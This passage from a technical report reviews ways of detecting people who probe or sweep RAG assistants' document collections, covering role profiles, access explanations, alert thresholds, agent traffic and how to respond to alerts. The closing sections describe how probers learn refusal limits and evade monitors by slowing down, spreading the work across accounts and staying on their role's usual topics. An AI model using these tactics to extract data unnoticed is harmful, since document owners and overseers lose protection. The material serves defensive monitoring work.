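Each term is the squared distance between the new query and one anchor. Yao, Shi and colleagues describe the index as a mean, but their formula is a sum, so scores for a role with twice as many anchors would be about twice as high. An operator should divide by the number of anchors, *n*, or set a separate threshold for each role.

The formula has a less obvious weakness. Writing *ā* for the average of the anchors' activations, one can rearrange it as

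$$\mathrm{ASI}(q)=n\,\lVert a(q)-\bar a\rVert^2+\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lVert a(q_j)-\bar a\rVert^2$$

The last sum is the same for every new query, so the index measures only the distance from the centre of the zone. This is a problem when a role has two distinct kinds of work. For example, if activations were single numbers, with one anchor at 0 for ward rotas and another at 10 for patient notes, a query at 5, which resembles neither, would score 25 + 25 = 50. A query at 0, identical to an anchor, would score 0 + 100 = 100 and look more suspicious. Measuring the distance to the nearest few anchors would avoid this.

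ControlNet uses a decision tree, a classifier made of simple cutoffs, to sort queries by their scores. Training such a classifier normally requires examples of both good and bad queries. When ControlNet flags a query, a small additional network adjusts the model's activations to steer its answer away from the forbidden material.

An operator who rents a model from another company usually can't see its activations. The tests used three small open models, and an operator could run one of these solely for detection.

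### What the MedicalSys experiment measured

Yao, Shi and colleagues worked with local hospitals to build MedicalSys, a dataset for testing whether ControlNet detects unauthorised access. It has over 20,000 samples, about 5,000 for each of four roles: medical practitioners, financial accountants, logistics administrators and human resources managers. Each sample contains a question, its answer and the passage they come from. In the attack, someone in one role tried to reach material that belonged to another role.

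The paper's summary reports an AUROC above 0.909 for detecting risks of all kinds. AUROC is another name for AUC, the measure used in the tests of sequence detectors. Averaged over the five risks in the study, it was 0.974, and accuracy was 94.7%. The results for unauthorised access were the weakest for accuracy:

| Model | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.915 | 68.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.911 | 67.0% |
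| Mistral-7B | 0.909 | 72.3% |

ControlNet therefore misjudged between 28% and 33% of the requests. Yao, Shi and colleagues attribute this to similarity between the roles' material. The threshold probably also contributed, because accuracy depends on where it is set, while AUROC measures only how well the scores rank requests. If the test had equal numbers of good and bad requests, and their scores followed bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would give an accuracy of about 83% at an AUROC of 0.91.

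The sample requests suggest that ControlNet does not recognise bad intent, even roughly, because each "malicious" request would be innocent from somebody in another role. In one, a doctor asks about the hospital's revenue and its spending on equipment, which is an ordinary question for an accountant. In another, an accountant asks how many pieces of equipment the hospital repaired yesterday, and in a third, a human resources manager asks about a patient's main complaint.

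The score is also the same for any two accountants who ask the same question with the same documents, even if one is preparing a budget and the other is curious about a colleague. A doctor who looks up a neighbour's medical history asks the kind of question doctors normally ask, so the query should fall well inside the doctors' zone.

Two other findings fit this reading. The model's early layers, which stay closest to the wording of the text, separated good requests from bad ones better than the later layers. Replacing five words in a query with synonyms, which preserves its topic, barely changed the AUROC for unauthorised access.

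The experiment shows that activations can separate four topics, though imperfectly. Yao, Shi and colleagues say that ControlNet controls access only at the level of topics. A permission filter would have handled the experiment's attacks more reliably, since every document in MedicalSys belongs to a known role. A harder and more useful test would use documents that several roles may open, with examples of proper and improper use by people in the same role.

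ControlNet could still help where documents have no reliable labels. Comparing each query's embedding with those of the role's past queries might work just as well, and it would take less computation because the operator already has the embeddings. The paper doesn't test this alternative; it compares ControlNet with three defences against malicious prompts.

### Role profiles for databases

Researchers had tried much the same experiment on company databases long before RAG. Bertino, Kamra and colleagues, in *Intrusion Detection in RBAC-administered Databases*, proposed building profiles of normal use from database logs, and Kamra and colleagues extended the method. They summarised each database query by its command, such as "select" or "update", and by the tables and columns that it used. They then trained a naive Bayes classifier, which guesses the role from the features *a<sub>i</sub>*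 of a query:

$$\hat r=\arg\max_r\;p(r)\prod_i p(a_i\mid r)$$

Here *p*(*r*) is the share of all queries that come from role *r*, and *p*(*a<sub>i</sub>* | *r*) is the share of that role's queries with feature *a<sub>i</sub>*. The classifier picks the role with the highest product, and the system raises an alarm if this isn't the user's actual role. In a RAG system, document labels or topic clusters could replace the tables and columns.

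The real data consisted of 8,368 queries from eight applications to a database with 130 tables. The log had no roles, so Kamra and colleagues treated each application as a role. They made anomalous queries by attaching the wrong role to normal ones, much as the attacks in MedicalSys are normal questions from the wrong person. The classifier missed only 2.4% to 2.6% of these, but it also flagged 17% to 19% of the normal queries. At that rate, a service with 1,000 normal queries a day would get at least 170 false alarms. Applications also tend to repeat queries more than people do, so employees could well be harder to classify.

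Part of the trouble may be that the classifier picks the most likely role, while the operator wants to know whether a query is unusual for the user's own role. Suppose nurses make 70% of a hospital's queries and accountants make 30%, and 2% of each group's queries are about annual leave. The classifier would attribute every leave question to a nurse and raise an alarm whenever an accountant asked one. For RAG, it is better to measure how rare the topic is within the user's role, as in the payroll example.

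Kamra and colleagues also tried to find anomalous queries with a general outlier test, but it missed most of them. They say this is probably because the swapped queries came from the same distribution as the normal ones. For example, a question about a disciplinary case is unremarkable among all the hospital's questions, and stands out only when the detector's input includes who asked it.

A profile based on topics doesn't measure how much a user retrieves. *Anomaly Detection Techniques for the Protection of Database Systems Against Insider Threats*, a thesis, observes that existing real-time detectors could spot unusual tables and columns but not an increase in the amount of data retrieved or in how often a user retrieved it. A doctor who reads 500 patients' notes in a week is still reading about topics that fit the role, so an operator also needs the sweep measures.

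### Learning who works together

Job titles are often a poor guide to who does similar work. A ward nurse has more in common with the doctors on that ward than with a nurse in another building. In *Detecting Anomalous Insiders in Collaborative Information Systems*, Chen, Nyemba and Malin (2012) used access logs rather than job titles to infer communities of users. Their system treats someone who does not fit well into any community as a possible threat. *Insider Threat Event Detection in User-System Interactions* (2017) applied a related method to a company's software code.

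*Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) used a method like that of Chen and colleagues to infer which groups of hospital staff worked together. Each record that two people have both opened strengthens the link between them by 1/*m*², where *m* is the total number of people who have opened it. A record that only two people have opened adds 1/4, while one that 1,000 people have opened adds one millionth. A clustering program then looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them.

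In the University of Michigan's hospital system, this produced groups that matched real teams, including one for the cancer centre and one for psychiatric care. Official department codes matched these teams less well. Doctors and nurses on the same team had different codes, and some medical students belonged with psychiatry that week because they were on a placement there.

In RAG, an operator would need to link users only through documents that ranked first or were cited in the answer. Otherwise, two people could look like colleagues because the same irrelevant passage kept appearing in their results.

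### Looking for a work reason

Fabbri and LeFevre used these groups to explain why employees opened patients' records. An explanation is a chain of database entries that leads from the patient to the employee. For example, Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, and Nurse Nick works with Dr Dave, so Nick had a reason to open Alice's record. Auditors can then concentrate on the accesses that have no explanation.

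The test used one week of logs, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 employees to the records of 124,000 patients. Four simple explanations covered 90% of the accesses: an appointment with the employee, a visit, a document the employee had written, or an earlier access by the same employee. The figure is this high largely because most accesses were repeats. When an employee opened a patient's record for the first time, appointments, visits and documents explained only 11% of cases, mainly because they name only the doctor in charge, not the rest of the team.

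Adding the inferred groups raised the total to over 94% of all accesses on the final day. Records of laboratory tests, medication and radiology also helped, and with those records and the groups, explanations of up to four steps covered 73% of first accesses.

With longer chains, the system also finds explanations for more improper accesses. Fabbri and LeFevre mixed the real log with an equal number of invented accesses that paired employees and patients at random. With appointments, visits and documents alone, about 93% of the accesses explained through the main groups were real. Adding laboratory, medication and radiology records lowered this to 66%. Random pairs are also an easy test, because a nosy employee is more likely to look up a colleague or a patient on a nearby ward, and the system may well find a chain of entries that connects them.

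Another gap arises when a system treats an employee's earlier access to a record as an explanation for later ones, because a single improper access then explains every repeat. An operator can close this gap by accepting a repeat only if the first access had some other explanation.

Even if 94% of accesses were explained, a week's log of 4.5 million would leave up to 270,000 unexplained. Many of these would come from people who serve the whole hospital. The departments with the most unexplained accesses included anaesthesiology and the nurses who help with intravenous lines. Fabbri and LeFevre's later paper, *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* (2012), added patients' diagnoses as a source of explanations. The research also led to a company, Maize Analytics. Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017) says that the company's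 product filters out 95% to 99% of accesses, but this is a sales claim and doesn't include the rate of wrongly excused accesses.

The method should transfer best to RAG collections organised by patient, client or case. An investigation file is linked by its case number to a handler and the handler's team. A general policy memo has no such link, and neither does a passage returned by accident. An operator could therefore begin with a role profile and look for a work-related reason only when a retrieval seems unusual. If the payroll clerk's six queries all concern a case in which the clerk is calculating back pay, an alert may be unnecessary.

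### Health-record research since 2025

More recent research has changed the models more than the evidence. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* (Iqbal, Raoof and colleagues, 2026) used a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record of behaviour and then tries to rebuild it. The network learns from normal behaviour, so a badly rebuilt record suggests something unusual. It achieved an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 would mean it caught every anomaly without a false alarm.

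However, the access logs were synthetic, so the result depends on how well the simulation matches a hospital. Iqbal and colleagues say that tests on real audit logs are rare and that researchers have not thoroughly examined how to set baselines for each role. *From Simulation to Healthcare* describes a security framework that learns normal use of health records and raises alerts for bursts of requests or attempts to access records outside a user's usual scope. It still compares activity with past behaviour, so it has the same weaknesses as earlier detectors when someone's duties change.

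### Hard cases

A job change can look like a stolen account if the operator compares each user's retrievals only with that user's earlier ones. When a nurse moves to the accounts department, it makes more sense to suspend that comparison for a few weeks and instead compare the nurse's retrievals with those other accountants made when they were new. The nurse may still need to finish some ward work, so the old role should remain valid until an agreed handover date. After that, retrieving ward documents no longer fits the nurse's role, and it may also reveal permissions that nobody removed.

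Covering for an absent colleague creates the same problem for a shorter time. If the staff calendar records the cover, the detector can treat the stand-in as having both roles until the colleague returns, but much cover is informal. Hospitals also have emergencies, and Kamra and colleagues suggest that a detector might hold back alarms when someone is managing one. Somebody could still review the logged retrievals afterwards. The system could also ask users to type a reason. Fabbri and LeFevre consider this too great a burden for every access, but it would be much lighter if it applied only to retrievals that do not fit the user's role. A prober could still type a false reason.

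Projects that cross departments may last for months, and a register of members with start and end dates would explain most of the unusual retrievals. Inferred groups can reveal a project without a register, but only after its members have retrieved some of the same documents. These groups also go out of date. Medical students at Michigan, for example, could change departments as often as once a week. More seriously, people who are curious about the same document can look like a team. If two clerks are the only people who read a secret redundancy file, that file strengthens the inferred link between them as much as any single document can. An operator should leave the most sensitive files out of the data used to infer groups.

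Small roles don't provide enough data for a reliable baseline. If a hospital's two radiation safety officers have made 100 queries between them without touching an investigation, their true rate isn't necessarily zero, because a rate of 3% would produce the same result about one time in 20. If they make 60 queries a month, six or more would touch an investigation in about one month in 110 at a rate of 3%, compared with 3 months in 100,000 at a rate of 1%.

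The database researchers used a correction that helps here. It acts as if the role had made *m* extra queries at the rate for the whole organisation:

$$\hat p=\frac{x+m\,p_0}{n+m}$$

In this formula, *x* is the number of the role's *n* queries that were about the topic, and *p*<sub>0</sub> is the rate across all users. With *m* = 100 and *p*<sub>0</sub> = 1%, the two safety officers get an estimated rate of 0.5%. A role with 9,900 queries, none about investigations, gets 0.01%. The estimate for a small role stays close to the general rate until the role has accumulated enough queries of its own. This prevents high-confidence alarms based on little data, but it also makes the detector less sensitive to what is special about the job. If the officers' work resembles that of another group, such as laboratory managers, the operator could use that group's rate for *p*<sub>0</sub>.

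Comparing users with colleagues in the same role fails when everyone in the role overreaches. If all the payroll clerks browse investigation files, the role's profile will treat this as normal. Kamra et al. assume that the training log contains no intrusions, and mention that the usual precaution is to remove outliers from it. That wouldn't help here, because a clerk who didn't browse the files would be the outlier. Before relying on a profile, the operator should show the owners of sensitive documents which roles retrieve them and how often. If an owner is surprised by the list, the documents are probably overshared.

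It also helps to count how many people retrieved each document without a work reason. Fabbri and LeFevre cite the hospital employees who improperly opened Britney Spears's medical record in 2008. If 40 nurses each looked up a famous patient once, none of them would differ much from the others, and one retrieval would be too few to stand out from a nurse's own past retrievals. But the count for that patient's record would be 40.

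## Setting thresholds and deciding what an alert triggers

A detector gives each user a score, and the operator has to decide how high a score warrants an investigator's attention. This is difficult mostly because so few people probe. Suppose 5,000 people use an assistant every day and a detector wrongly flags 1% of them. Investigators receive 50 false alerts a day, or 1,000 in a month of 20 working days. If two people are probing and the detector catches both, only 2 of the 1,002 alerts (0.2%) are true.

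### Working back from an alert budget

Overlooking this arithmetic is called the base-rate fallacy. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to intrusion detection, arguing that even a very accurate detector produces too many false alarms when attacks are rare. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that most machine-learning detectors still raised false alarms in about 1 case in 100, and few got that rate down to 1 in 1,000. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites one large security operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts related to true attacks.

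It is easier to start from the alert budget, the number of alerts investigators can examine in a given period. If they can examine five a day, the detector can wrongly flag at most 5 of the 5,000 users a day, or 0.1%.

| False-alarm rate per user per day | False alerts a day | False alerts a month | True alerts, if both probers are caught | Chance that an honest user is flagged within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
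| 1% | 50 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 100 | 2% | 21% |
| 0.01% | 0.5 | 10 | 17% | 2% |

The last column assumes 240 working days and randomly distributed false alarms. In practice, false alarms tend to involve the same people repeatedly, because some jobs require unusual retrievals every day. The table's results for the lower false-alarm rates are also optimistic, since a stricter threshold may miss one of the probers. The false-alarm rate would have to be 0.002% for half the alerts to be true.

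All detectors have to share one alert budget. An operator might allow two alerts a day from the detector for sweeps, two from the one for role misfits and one from the one for targeted probes. Going over budget does more harm than leaving a few alerts unread. Ndichu and colleagues describe how analysts who keep getting poor alerts start to suppress whole categories and skim the rest by severity, which creates blind spots.

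A language model could read the alerts first and close the false ones. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested this in a simulation modelled on Google's published infrastructure. The models closed about 90% of the false alerts, but they also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks. A more cautious system sent the riskiest alerts straight to people and let the model close others only when it was very confident. With Gemini 4, this system reduced false alerts from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and lost none of the detected attacks in three simulated worlds, but it lost four in three further worlds. A model can therefore reduce the number of alerts people have to review, as long as it cannot close the most serious ones.

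### Why balanced tests and AUROC say little about alerts

Researchers often test a detector on equal numbers of attacks and innocent cases. Choi and colleagues did this with Mirabel, the detector for targeted probes, and 76% of the queries it flagged in one test on medical documents were real probes. The share in service depends on how common probes are. If *π* is the share of queries that are probes, *r* the share of probes that the detector catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, then the share of alerts that are true is

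$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

In that test, *π* was 0.5, *r* was 1 and *f* was about 0.31. If only one query in 10,000 were a probe, about one in 3,100 of the same detector's alerts would be correct.

AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random attack above a random innocent case, doesn't depend on how common attacks are. But it averages over every possible threshold, including many that would flag a third of the staff. If the scores of attacks and of innocent cases follow bell curves of equal width, one can calculate how many attacks a detector catches at a tolerable false-alarm rate:

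| AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 33% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% |

Real curves can be worse. The sequence detector that Wang and colleagues tried against the IKEA attack caught 3% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, whereas its AUC of 0.76 would correspond to 9%.

Canale instead measured the share of attacks a system finds before it produces ten false alerts in a day. Simple pattern-matching rules found 73% of the attacks when false alerts were not limited, but they produced 4,640 false alerts a day. They found 1% when limited to 100 false alerts a day and none when limited to ten.

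AUROC can also reward a detector for telling people apart. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, studied a model that learned ordinary working days from simulated office logs and scored each new day by how badly it predicted that day's record. The usual AUROC compares days of misuse with anybody's normal days, and 99.53% of those pairs involved two different people. An investigator with one person's file needs to know which of that person's days were odd. On that narrower test the detector scored 0.684, which rose to 0.851 when Angdembay excluded prediction errors on profile fields, such as the worker's place in the organisation.

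### Choosing units and windows

Tuning starts with the unit that the detector judges. This can be a query, a session or a user-day, meaning everything that one person does in a day. If each of the 5,000 users asks 12 questions a day in two sessions, a budget of five alerts allows these rates:

| Unit | Number a day | False-alarm rate that gives five alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 60,000 | 0.008% |
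| Session | 10,000 | 0.05% |
| User-day | 5,000 | 0.1% |

Detectors that judge single queries can't meet the first of these. The LLM judge that flagged 0.2% of ordinary questions would produce 120 false alerts a day here, and CanaryRAG, which flagged 0.08% to 0.15%, would produce 48 to 90. Their results are more useful as one input to a user-day score. Scoring by user-day also suits investigators, who have to make decisions about people rather than single queries.

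A score for today can still use activity from earlier days. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) compared time windows of a minute, an hour and a day for ranking alerts from ordinary security tools. Counting a machine's alerts worked best over a minute, and counting the different kinds of alert worked best over an hour. Retrieval signals probably need different windows too, such as an hour for pace, a day for role misfits and several months for coverage.

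Canale's system kept a running risk score for each user or machine that faded with time. When the score's half-life was raised from one hour to 24, false alerts rose from 9.7 to 120 a day, presumably because small, unrelated oddities had longer to add up. Coverage is less affected because it counts distinct documents rather than suspicious moments, so it is the better measure to keep for months.

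Uetz and colleagues also found that a window centred on an event ranked alerts better than one covering only earlier activity, but a centred window delays the score by half its length. An operator could use a backward-looking score to slow down a script within minutes, and a fuller score each night to decide which alerts people should read in the morning. If someone's score stays high for a week, the system should add each day's evidence to one open case instead of raising a new alert every day.

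### Baselines and new users

The next step is to build a baseline for each role from a period that includes the role's normal work cycle. Eight weeks would cover two month-ends for an accountant but might miss the annual audit.

Thresholds are hard to set for roles with few users because they depend on rare, extreme days. Fifty accountants produce 2,000 user-days in eight weeks, and only about two of those would exceed a threshold with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, which is too few to place it reliably. The operator can instead express each score relative to its role, for example as a multiple of the role's median, and then pool all the roles. With 5,000 users, the pool holds 200,000 user-days, about 200 of them above the threshold. Some roles vary more than others even after this adjustment, so the operator should check that no single role produces most of the alerts.

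For a new user, the operator can blend the average for earlier recruits with the user's own record as it grows. The operator can apply the same correction as for small roles, counting the recruits' average as *m* extra days. Suppose earlier recruits averaged 30 new documents a day and a new accountant has averaged 50 over ten days. With *m* = 20, the accountant's expected number for the next day is (10 × 50 + 20 × 30) / 30, or about 37.

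If someone has been sweeping the collection since their first day, this method would gradually come to treat that behavior as normal. The operator can prevent this by capping the expected value at a level that few earlier recruits reached. For outside subscribers, the operator can use data from the first weeks of earlier customers on the same plan.

### Replaying probes through real logs

Before choosing a threshold, the operator needs to know what the detector would catch. Real probing is too rare to test with, but the operator can add simulated cases to a copy of the log.

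Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, applied this method to industrial equipment. Blakely took sensor records of normal operation from a simulated chemical process and a real facility with liquid-sodium equipment, added disturbances that imitated cyberattacks, and ran 11 detectors with a false-alarm limit of 0.1%. On the simulator, at the second of four severity levels, the traditional statistical detectors caught every instance of six of the seven disturbances. Detection rates were lower at the real facility, and the drop varied by detector, but detectors that did well on the simulator also tended to do well there. An operator can therefore use other people's results to choose a detector but has to test its detection rate locally.

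For a retrieval log, the replay could run as follows:

1. Split the copied log by date. Use the oldest part to build baselines, the next to set thresholds and the newest to test them.
2. Choose real accounts at random from several roles, including some busy ones.
3. Add a simulated sweep to each account's real work, at paces such as 20, 100 and 500 new documents a day. Take the added results from the live retrieval system, through a test account, so that they contain realistic repeats.
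4. Add role misfits to other accounts. Swapping two people's whole records is an easy test, while adding six queries about investigations to a payroll clerk's ordinary month is a much harder one.
5. For each simulated case, record whether the detector raised an alert and how many documents the account had retrieved by then.

The last figure matters as much as the share caught. If the detector flags a sweep of 100 documents a day on the sixth day, the prober already has 600 documents, or 6% of a collection of 10,000.

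The real part of the log may also contain unnoticed probing, so someone should review the highest-scoring real user-days before the operator counts them as false alarms.

### Setting the threshold and checking it again

Setting the threshold from these scores is simple. With 5,000 users and 20 working days, a month has 100,000 user-days. A limit of five alerts a day allows 100 alerts that month, so the threshold goes at the hundredth-highest score.

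The number of alerts will vary around five a day. If false alarms were independent, ten or more would arrive on about one day in 31, but a reorganisation could set off dozens at once. Canale fixed thresholds on three simulated worlds and applied them to seven others with a budget of ten false alerts a day. The better systems averaged between 8.7 and 11.0, but each went over budget in two to four of the seven worlds.

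The alternative is to review the five highest-scoring cases each day, however low their scores are. This keeps the workload steady, but it wastes time on quiet days and can leave out a real case on a busy one. A threshold with a short backlog seems better, as long as the most serious alerts are reviewed first.

The operator then has to keep checking the false-alarm rate, because it can move away from its target while the detector still appears to work well. Canale describes a malware classifier whose AUC never fell below 0.9986 over eleven months. Its threshold was meant to give a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but the actual rate reached 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. With 5,000 users, 0.62% would mean 31 false alarms a day instead of five.

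The number of alerts is therefore a better warning than AUC. If 25 false alerts are expected in a five-day week, a week with fewer than 15 or more than 35 alerts is worth investigating. A new batch of documents, a different embedding model or a change in the number of passages per query is also a reason to repeat the replay. Growth is another reason, because in Canale's simulation the share of attacks that one system found within the budget fell from 62% to 32% when the number of people and the amount of traffic both increased tenfold.

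### Combining weak signals

Two signals that are each too common to justify an alert may justify one together. Suppose a hospital accountant retrieves 60 new documents in a day, and 2 of the accountant's 14 queries concern personnel investigations. Each figure falls in the top 1% of user-days for the role. Alerting on either signal alone would flag 50 people a day across the hospital, ten times the alert budget.

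If the signals were independent, both would appear for 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of users, or one person every two days. But the signals are related, because someone who covers for a colleague will retrieve many new documents and also stray outside their usual subjects. Suppose the past log contains three people a day with both signals, six times the predicted number. Three a day still fits the budget and leaves room for two alerts from single, stronger signals, so the accountant's case deserves a review. The operator should use the count from the log, because the multiplied probability would make the case look far more suspicious than it is.

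Several common formulas hide the same assumption. One of them, called noisy-OR, updates a risk *r* with a new signal of weight *w*:

$$r_{\text{new}}=1-(1-r)(1-w)$$

Three signals of 0.5 give a combined risk of 0.875. If the signals are query volume, coverage and new-document rate, one busy afternoon may raise all three, and the formula would then count the same activity three times. An operator can avoid much of this by grouping signals that measure similar things and combining only the highest signal from each group. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) uses a similar rule, which requires at least two distinct types of evidence before a case is escalated.

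Signals that fire often should also count for less. Canale divided each signal's score by 1 + *f*/10, where *f* is the number of times its rule fires in a day. A score of 0.8 from a rule that fires 90 times a day therefore becomes 0.08. With a limit of ten false alerts a day, adding up the raw scores found 2% of the attacks, plain noisy-OR found 10%, and noisy-OR with this discount found 49%.

Uetz and colleagues ranked alerts by a weighted average of five signals, giving the most weight to the variety of alerts from one machine. The top tenth of the ranking contained 43 of the 44 true alerts in a dataset of 9,186. But a tenth of 5,000 users would be 500 people a day, so the result doesn't show how well the ranking would work for a team that can review only five.

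They also warn about the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores before taking a root. If a payroll clerk scores 0.95 for role misfit and 0.01 for coverage, the geometric mean is about 0.10, so the low score hides the high one. Even the ordinary average is only 0.48. A very high score on one signal should therefore be enough to raise an alert.

### When agents change what is normal

An agent sends many queries for a question that a person might look up with one. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) reports tests in which the median was 14 searches per question with one model and 33 with another. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 users start giving an agent one of their questions each day, and it makes 20 searches per question. Total daily queries rise by only about 16%, from 60,000 to 69,500, but each of those 500 users goes from 12 queries to 31.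 If the old threshold was 30 queries per user per day, it now produces 500 extra alerts a day.

Raising the threshold for everybody would stop the alerts but make it easier to miss a person who sweeps the collection by hand. A better approach is to use the agent field in the log to separate agents' retrievals from people's, and to keep the old baseline only for queries people type themselves. If the old log didn't identify agents, the operator can't separate the two afterwards and has to start a new baseline.

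The baseline should record the upper end of the range, such as the 99.9th percentile, because an average doesn't show how many searches an agent may make on one question. One small model in *A Picture of Agentic Search* averaged about one search for every two questions but made as many as 186 on a single question. Each agent and each type of task should have its own baseline. In the real requests studied in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, agents asked for an average of 7.7 documents per query when looking for facts and 37.3 when looking for instructions.

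That study also found that 89% of an agent's steps came less than a minute apart, and it ended a session after a gap of ten minutes instead of the 30 that researchers usually allow for people. Traffic was uneven, with 2.49 million requests in the busiest week, over four times the average. A few weeks of agent records may miss such peaks, so the operator should record alerts without acting on them until the baseline has settled. In the meantime, a fixed limit on each person's total coverage, including what agents retrieve for them, can provide protection.

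A new agent may also go completely unmonitored. Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls* explains that agents in the company's risk-management software do not inherit the policies that cover other users. Administrators have to add each agent; otherwise, an agent that copies data out produces no risk signal.

### Matching the response to the evidence

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, suspending everyone who triggered an alert would lock out 100 honest people a month to stop two probers. Automatic responses should therefore be mild and easy to reverse, and a person should decide whether to take more severe action.

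| Response | Evidence that could justify it | Cost to an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Record only | One weak signal | None at the time, but more personal data in the case file |
| Slow the answers down | A pace far above the role's baseline | Ten extra seconds on each of 30 questions adds five minutes a day |
| Return fewer passages | Fast-rising coverage | Broad questions may get incomplete answers |
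| Ask for a reason | Retrievals outside the role | An interruption, and the sense of being watched |
| Withhold sensitive documents | Two different kinds of signal | A wrong decision, if the user doesn't know that something is missing |
| Suspend access to the assistant | Rapid copying in progress, or signs of a stolen account | Lost work, perhaps at an urgent moment |
| Investigate the person | Evidence that has survived a review of the alert | Stress, and damage to a reputation even after the person is cleared |

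Returning fewer passages may offer the best trade-off between security and answer quality of these responses. In Choi and colleagues' undefended system, going from 20 passages to five lowered retrieval recall from 35.4% to 22.2% on one set of questions and from 70.5% to 57.5% on another. The share of correct answers hardly changed, at 26.3% and 27.2% on the first set and 72.5% and 73.0% on the second. The same reduction more than halved the RAGCrawler attack's coverage of one collection. However, Choi and colleagues used factual questions answered from Wikipedia, and a lawyer who asks which of a firm's contracts contain a certain clause needs the system to retrieve all of them.

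Withholding documents needs the most care in a hospital. If the system silently removes a record of a patient's allergy, the doctor may prescribe the wrong drug. For material like that, the system should either show the document and alert someone, or tell the doctor that it has left something out.

Microsoft's *Help dynamically mitigate risks with Adaptive Protection* similarly describes three levels of risk, each with its own restrictions on the user. For organisations that want few false positives, Microsoft recommends just recording activity at the lowest level and reminding users of the terms of use at the middle one. In this setup, users are blocked only at the highest level, which requires an alert that somebody has confirmed. Blocking a user from a labelled site also stops Copilot from drawing on that site. In another guide, Microsoft suggests letting users at the middle level override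 a restriction if they give a justification.

By default, a risk level expires after seven days, or sooner if an investigator dismisses the alert. A retrieval system should also lift its restrictions automatically, because otherwise a user flagged by mistake can stay restricted long after people have forgotten the alert.

### Why a visible refusal helps the prober

Suppose the assistant refuses to answer once a user has retrieved 200 new documents in a day. A prober who is refused can count the documents, stop at 190 the next day and never trigger the refusal again. Even a prober without an exact count can use each answer or refusal to narrow the range, and would need about ten attempts to find a limit between 1 and 1,000.

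Choi and colleagues also point out that if a system rejects every suspicious query, the prober can learn which phrases it filters and avoid them.

Less noticeable responses reveal less about the limit that triggers an alert. The system can wait until the next day to act, vary the limit a little between users, or slow its replies gradually so that no single query marks the boundary. But honest users can't correct a mistake they don't know about. A reasonable compromise is to tell everyone that limits exist and how to appeal, without publishing the exact values.

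Unlike a detection threshold, a quota works even when everyone knows it. If a subscription allows 2,000 documents a month, a subscriber who stops at 1,999 has taken no more than the publisher agreed to provide. An operator can publish the quota and keep the detector's lower thresholds private.

### What to check before accusing anyone

An alert is not evidence of misconduct. Angdembay points out that a high score can mean that the day was unusual for the worker, that the worker differs from the people the detector learned from, or that the record contains details that are hard to predict. Angdembay also cites incident-response guidance that separates detecting an anomaly from the inquiry that confirms or refutes it. In practice, an investigator should be as ready to clear the person as to build a case. The checks could go in this order, beginning with those that need nobody else to know:

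1. **The record.** Was the role correct on that day, and had the operator recently changed the index or the number of passages? Are any events missing or duplicated?
2. **Who searched.** Did the person type the queries, or did an agent, a scheduled task or an intruder with the person's password send them?
3. **What the person asked for.** A sensitive file that ranked first for a query naming it means much more than one that came fifth for a question about holiday dates.
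4. **The permission.** Who can open the file, who decided that, and did the owner intend it?
5. **The work.** Do case assignments, staff rotas, project lists or audit plans explain the retrievals?
6. **The comparison.** Do colleagues with the same duties look similar, or only colleagues with the same job title?
7. **The loss.** Which passages reached the model, and which did the answers cite?

The permission check may show that the alert resulted from overly broad access to a document rather than from misconduct by the user. Suppose a clerk triggers an alert by retrieving the list of planned redundancies, and the log shows that 35 people have retrieved it, although its owner meant it for four. Most of the 35 probably received it in reply to an ordinary question.

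A retrieval can be suspicious even when permissions allow it. If the clerk then searched for each colleague's name alongside the word "redundancy", the queries suggest that the clerk was deliberately looking for this information. But the motive would still be unclear, because someone who had just found their own name on a redundancy list might do the same.

Even good checks leave more innocent people than guilty ones under suspicion. Suppose a month produces 100 false alerts and two true ones, and looking for a work reason clears 90% of the honest users and neither of the probers. Twelve people remain, ten of them innocent. The investigator should therefore begin any conversation with an open question about what the person was working on, and not involve the person's manager unless only the manager can confirm the answer.

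The investigator should then record the outcome, including the reason for clearing someone. Some systems adjust each user's threshold according to past alerts. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* includes a "trust score" that does this, counting false alerts as well as true ones. An operator who uses such a score should exclude alerts that an investigator has dismissed. Otherwise, each false alert could make a person with an unusual job easier to flag again.

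## How probing avoids detection and what that costs the prober

A prober who expects monitoring can try to make the probing look like normal use. The main drawbacks are that this takes more time and more accounts and produces a worse copy. Probing itself costs little. Running RAGCrawler's own language model cost Yao and colleagues between 33 and 53 cents per test collection. At the $20 per 1,000 requests they quote for one commercial search service, even RAGCrawler's longest sweep to 70% coverage would have cost about $81.

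| What the prober does | Signal it weakens | What the operator can still see | Main cost to the prober |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks ordinary questions | Suspicious wording | Which documents came back | The exact text |
| Slows down | Counts over a day or a week | Distinct documents over many months | Time |
| Uses many accounts | Counts per user | Shared payment, devices and timing, and what the accounts retrieved between them | Accounts, which the operator may ban together |
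| Keeps to the role's usual topics | Role misfit | How much of each topic the user has retrieved | Everything outside those topics |
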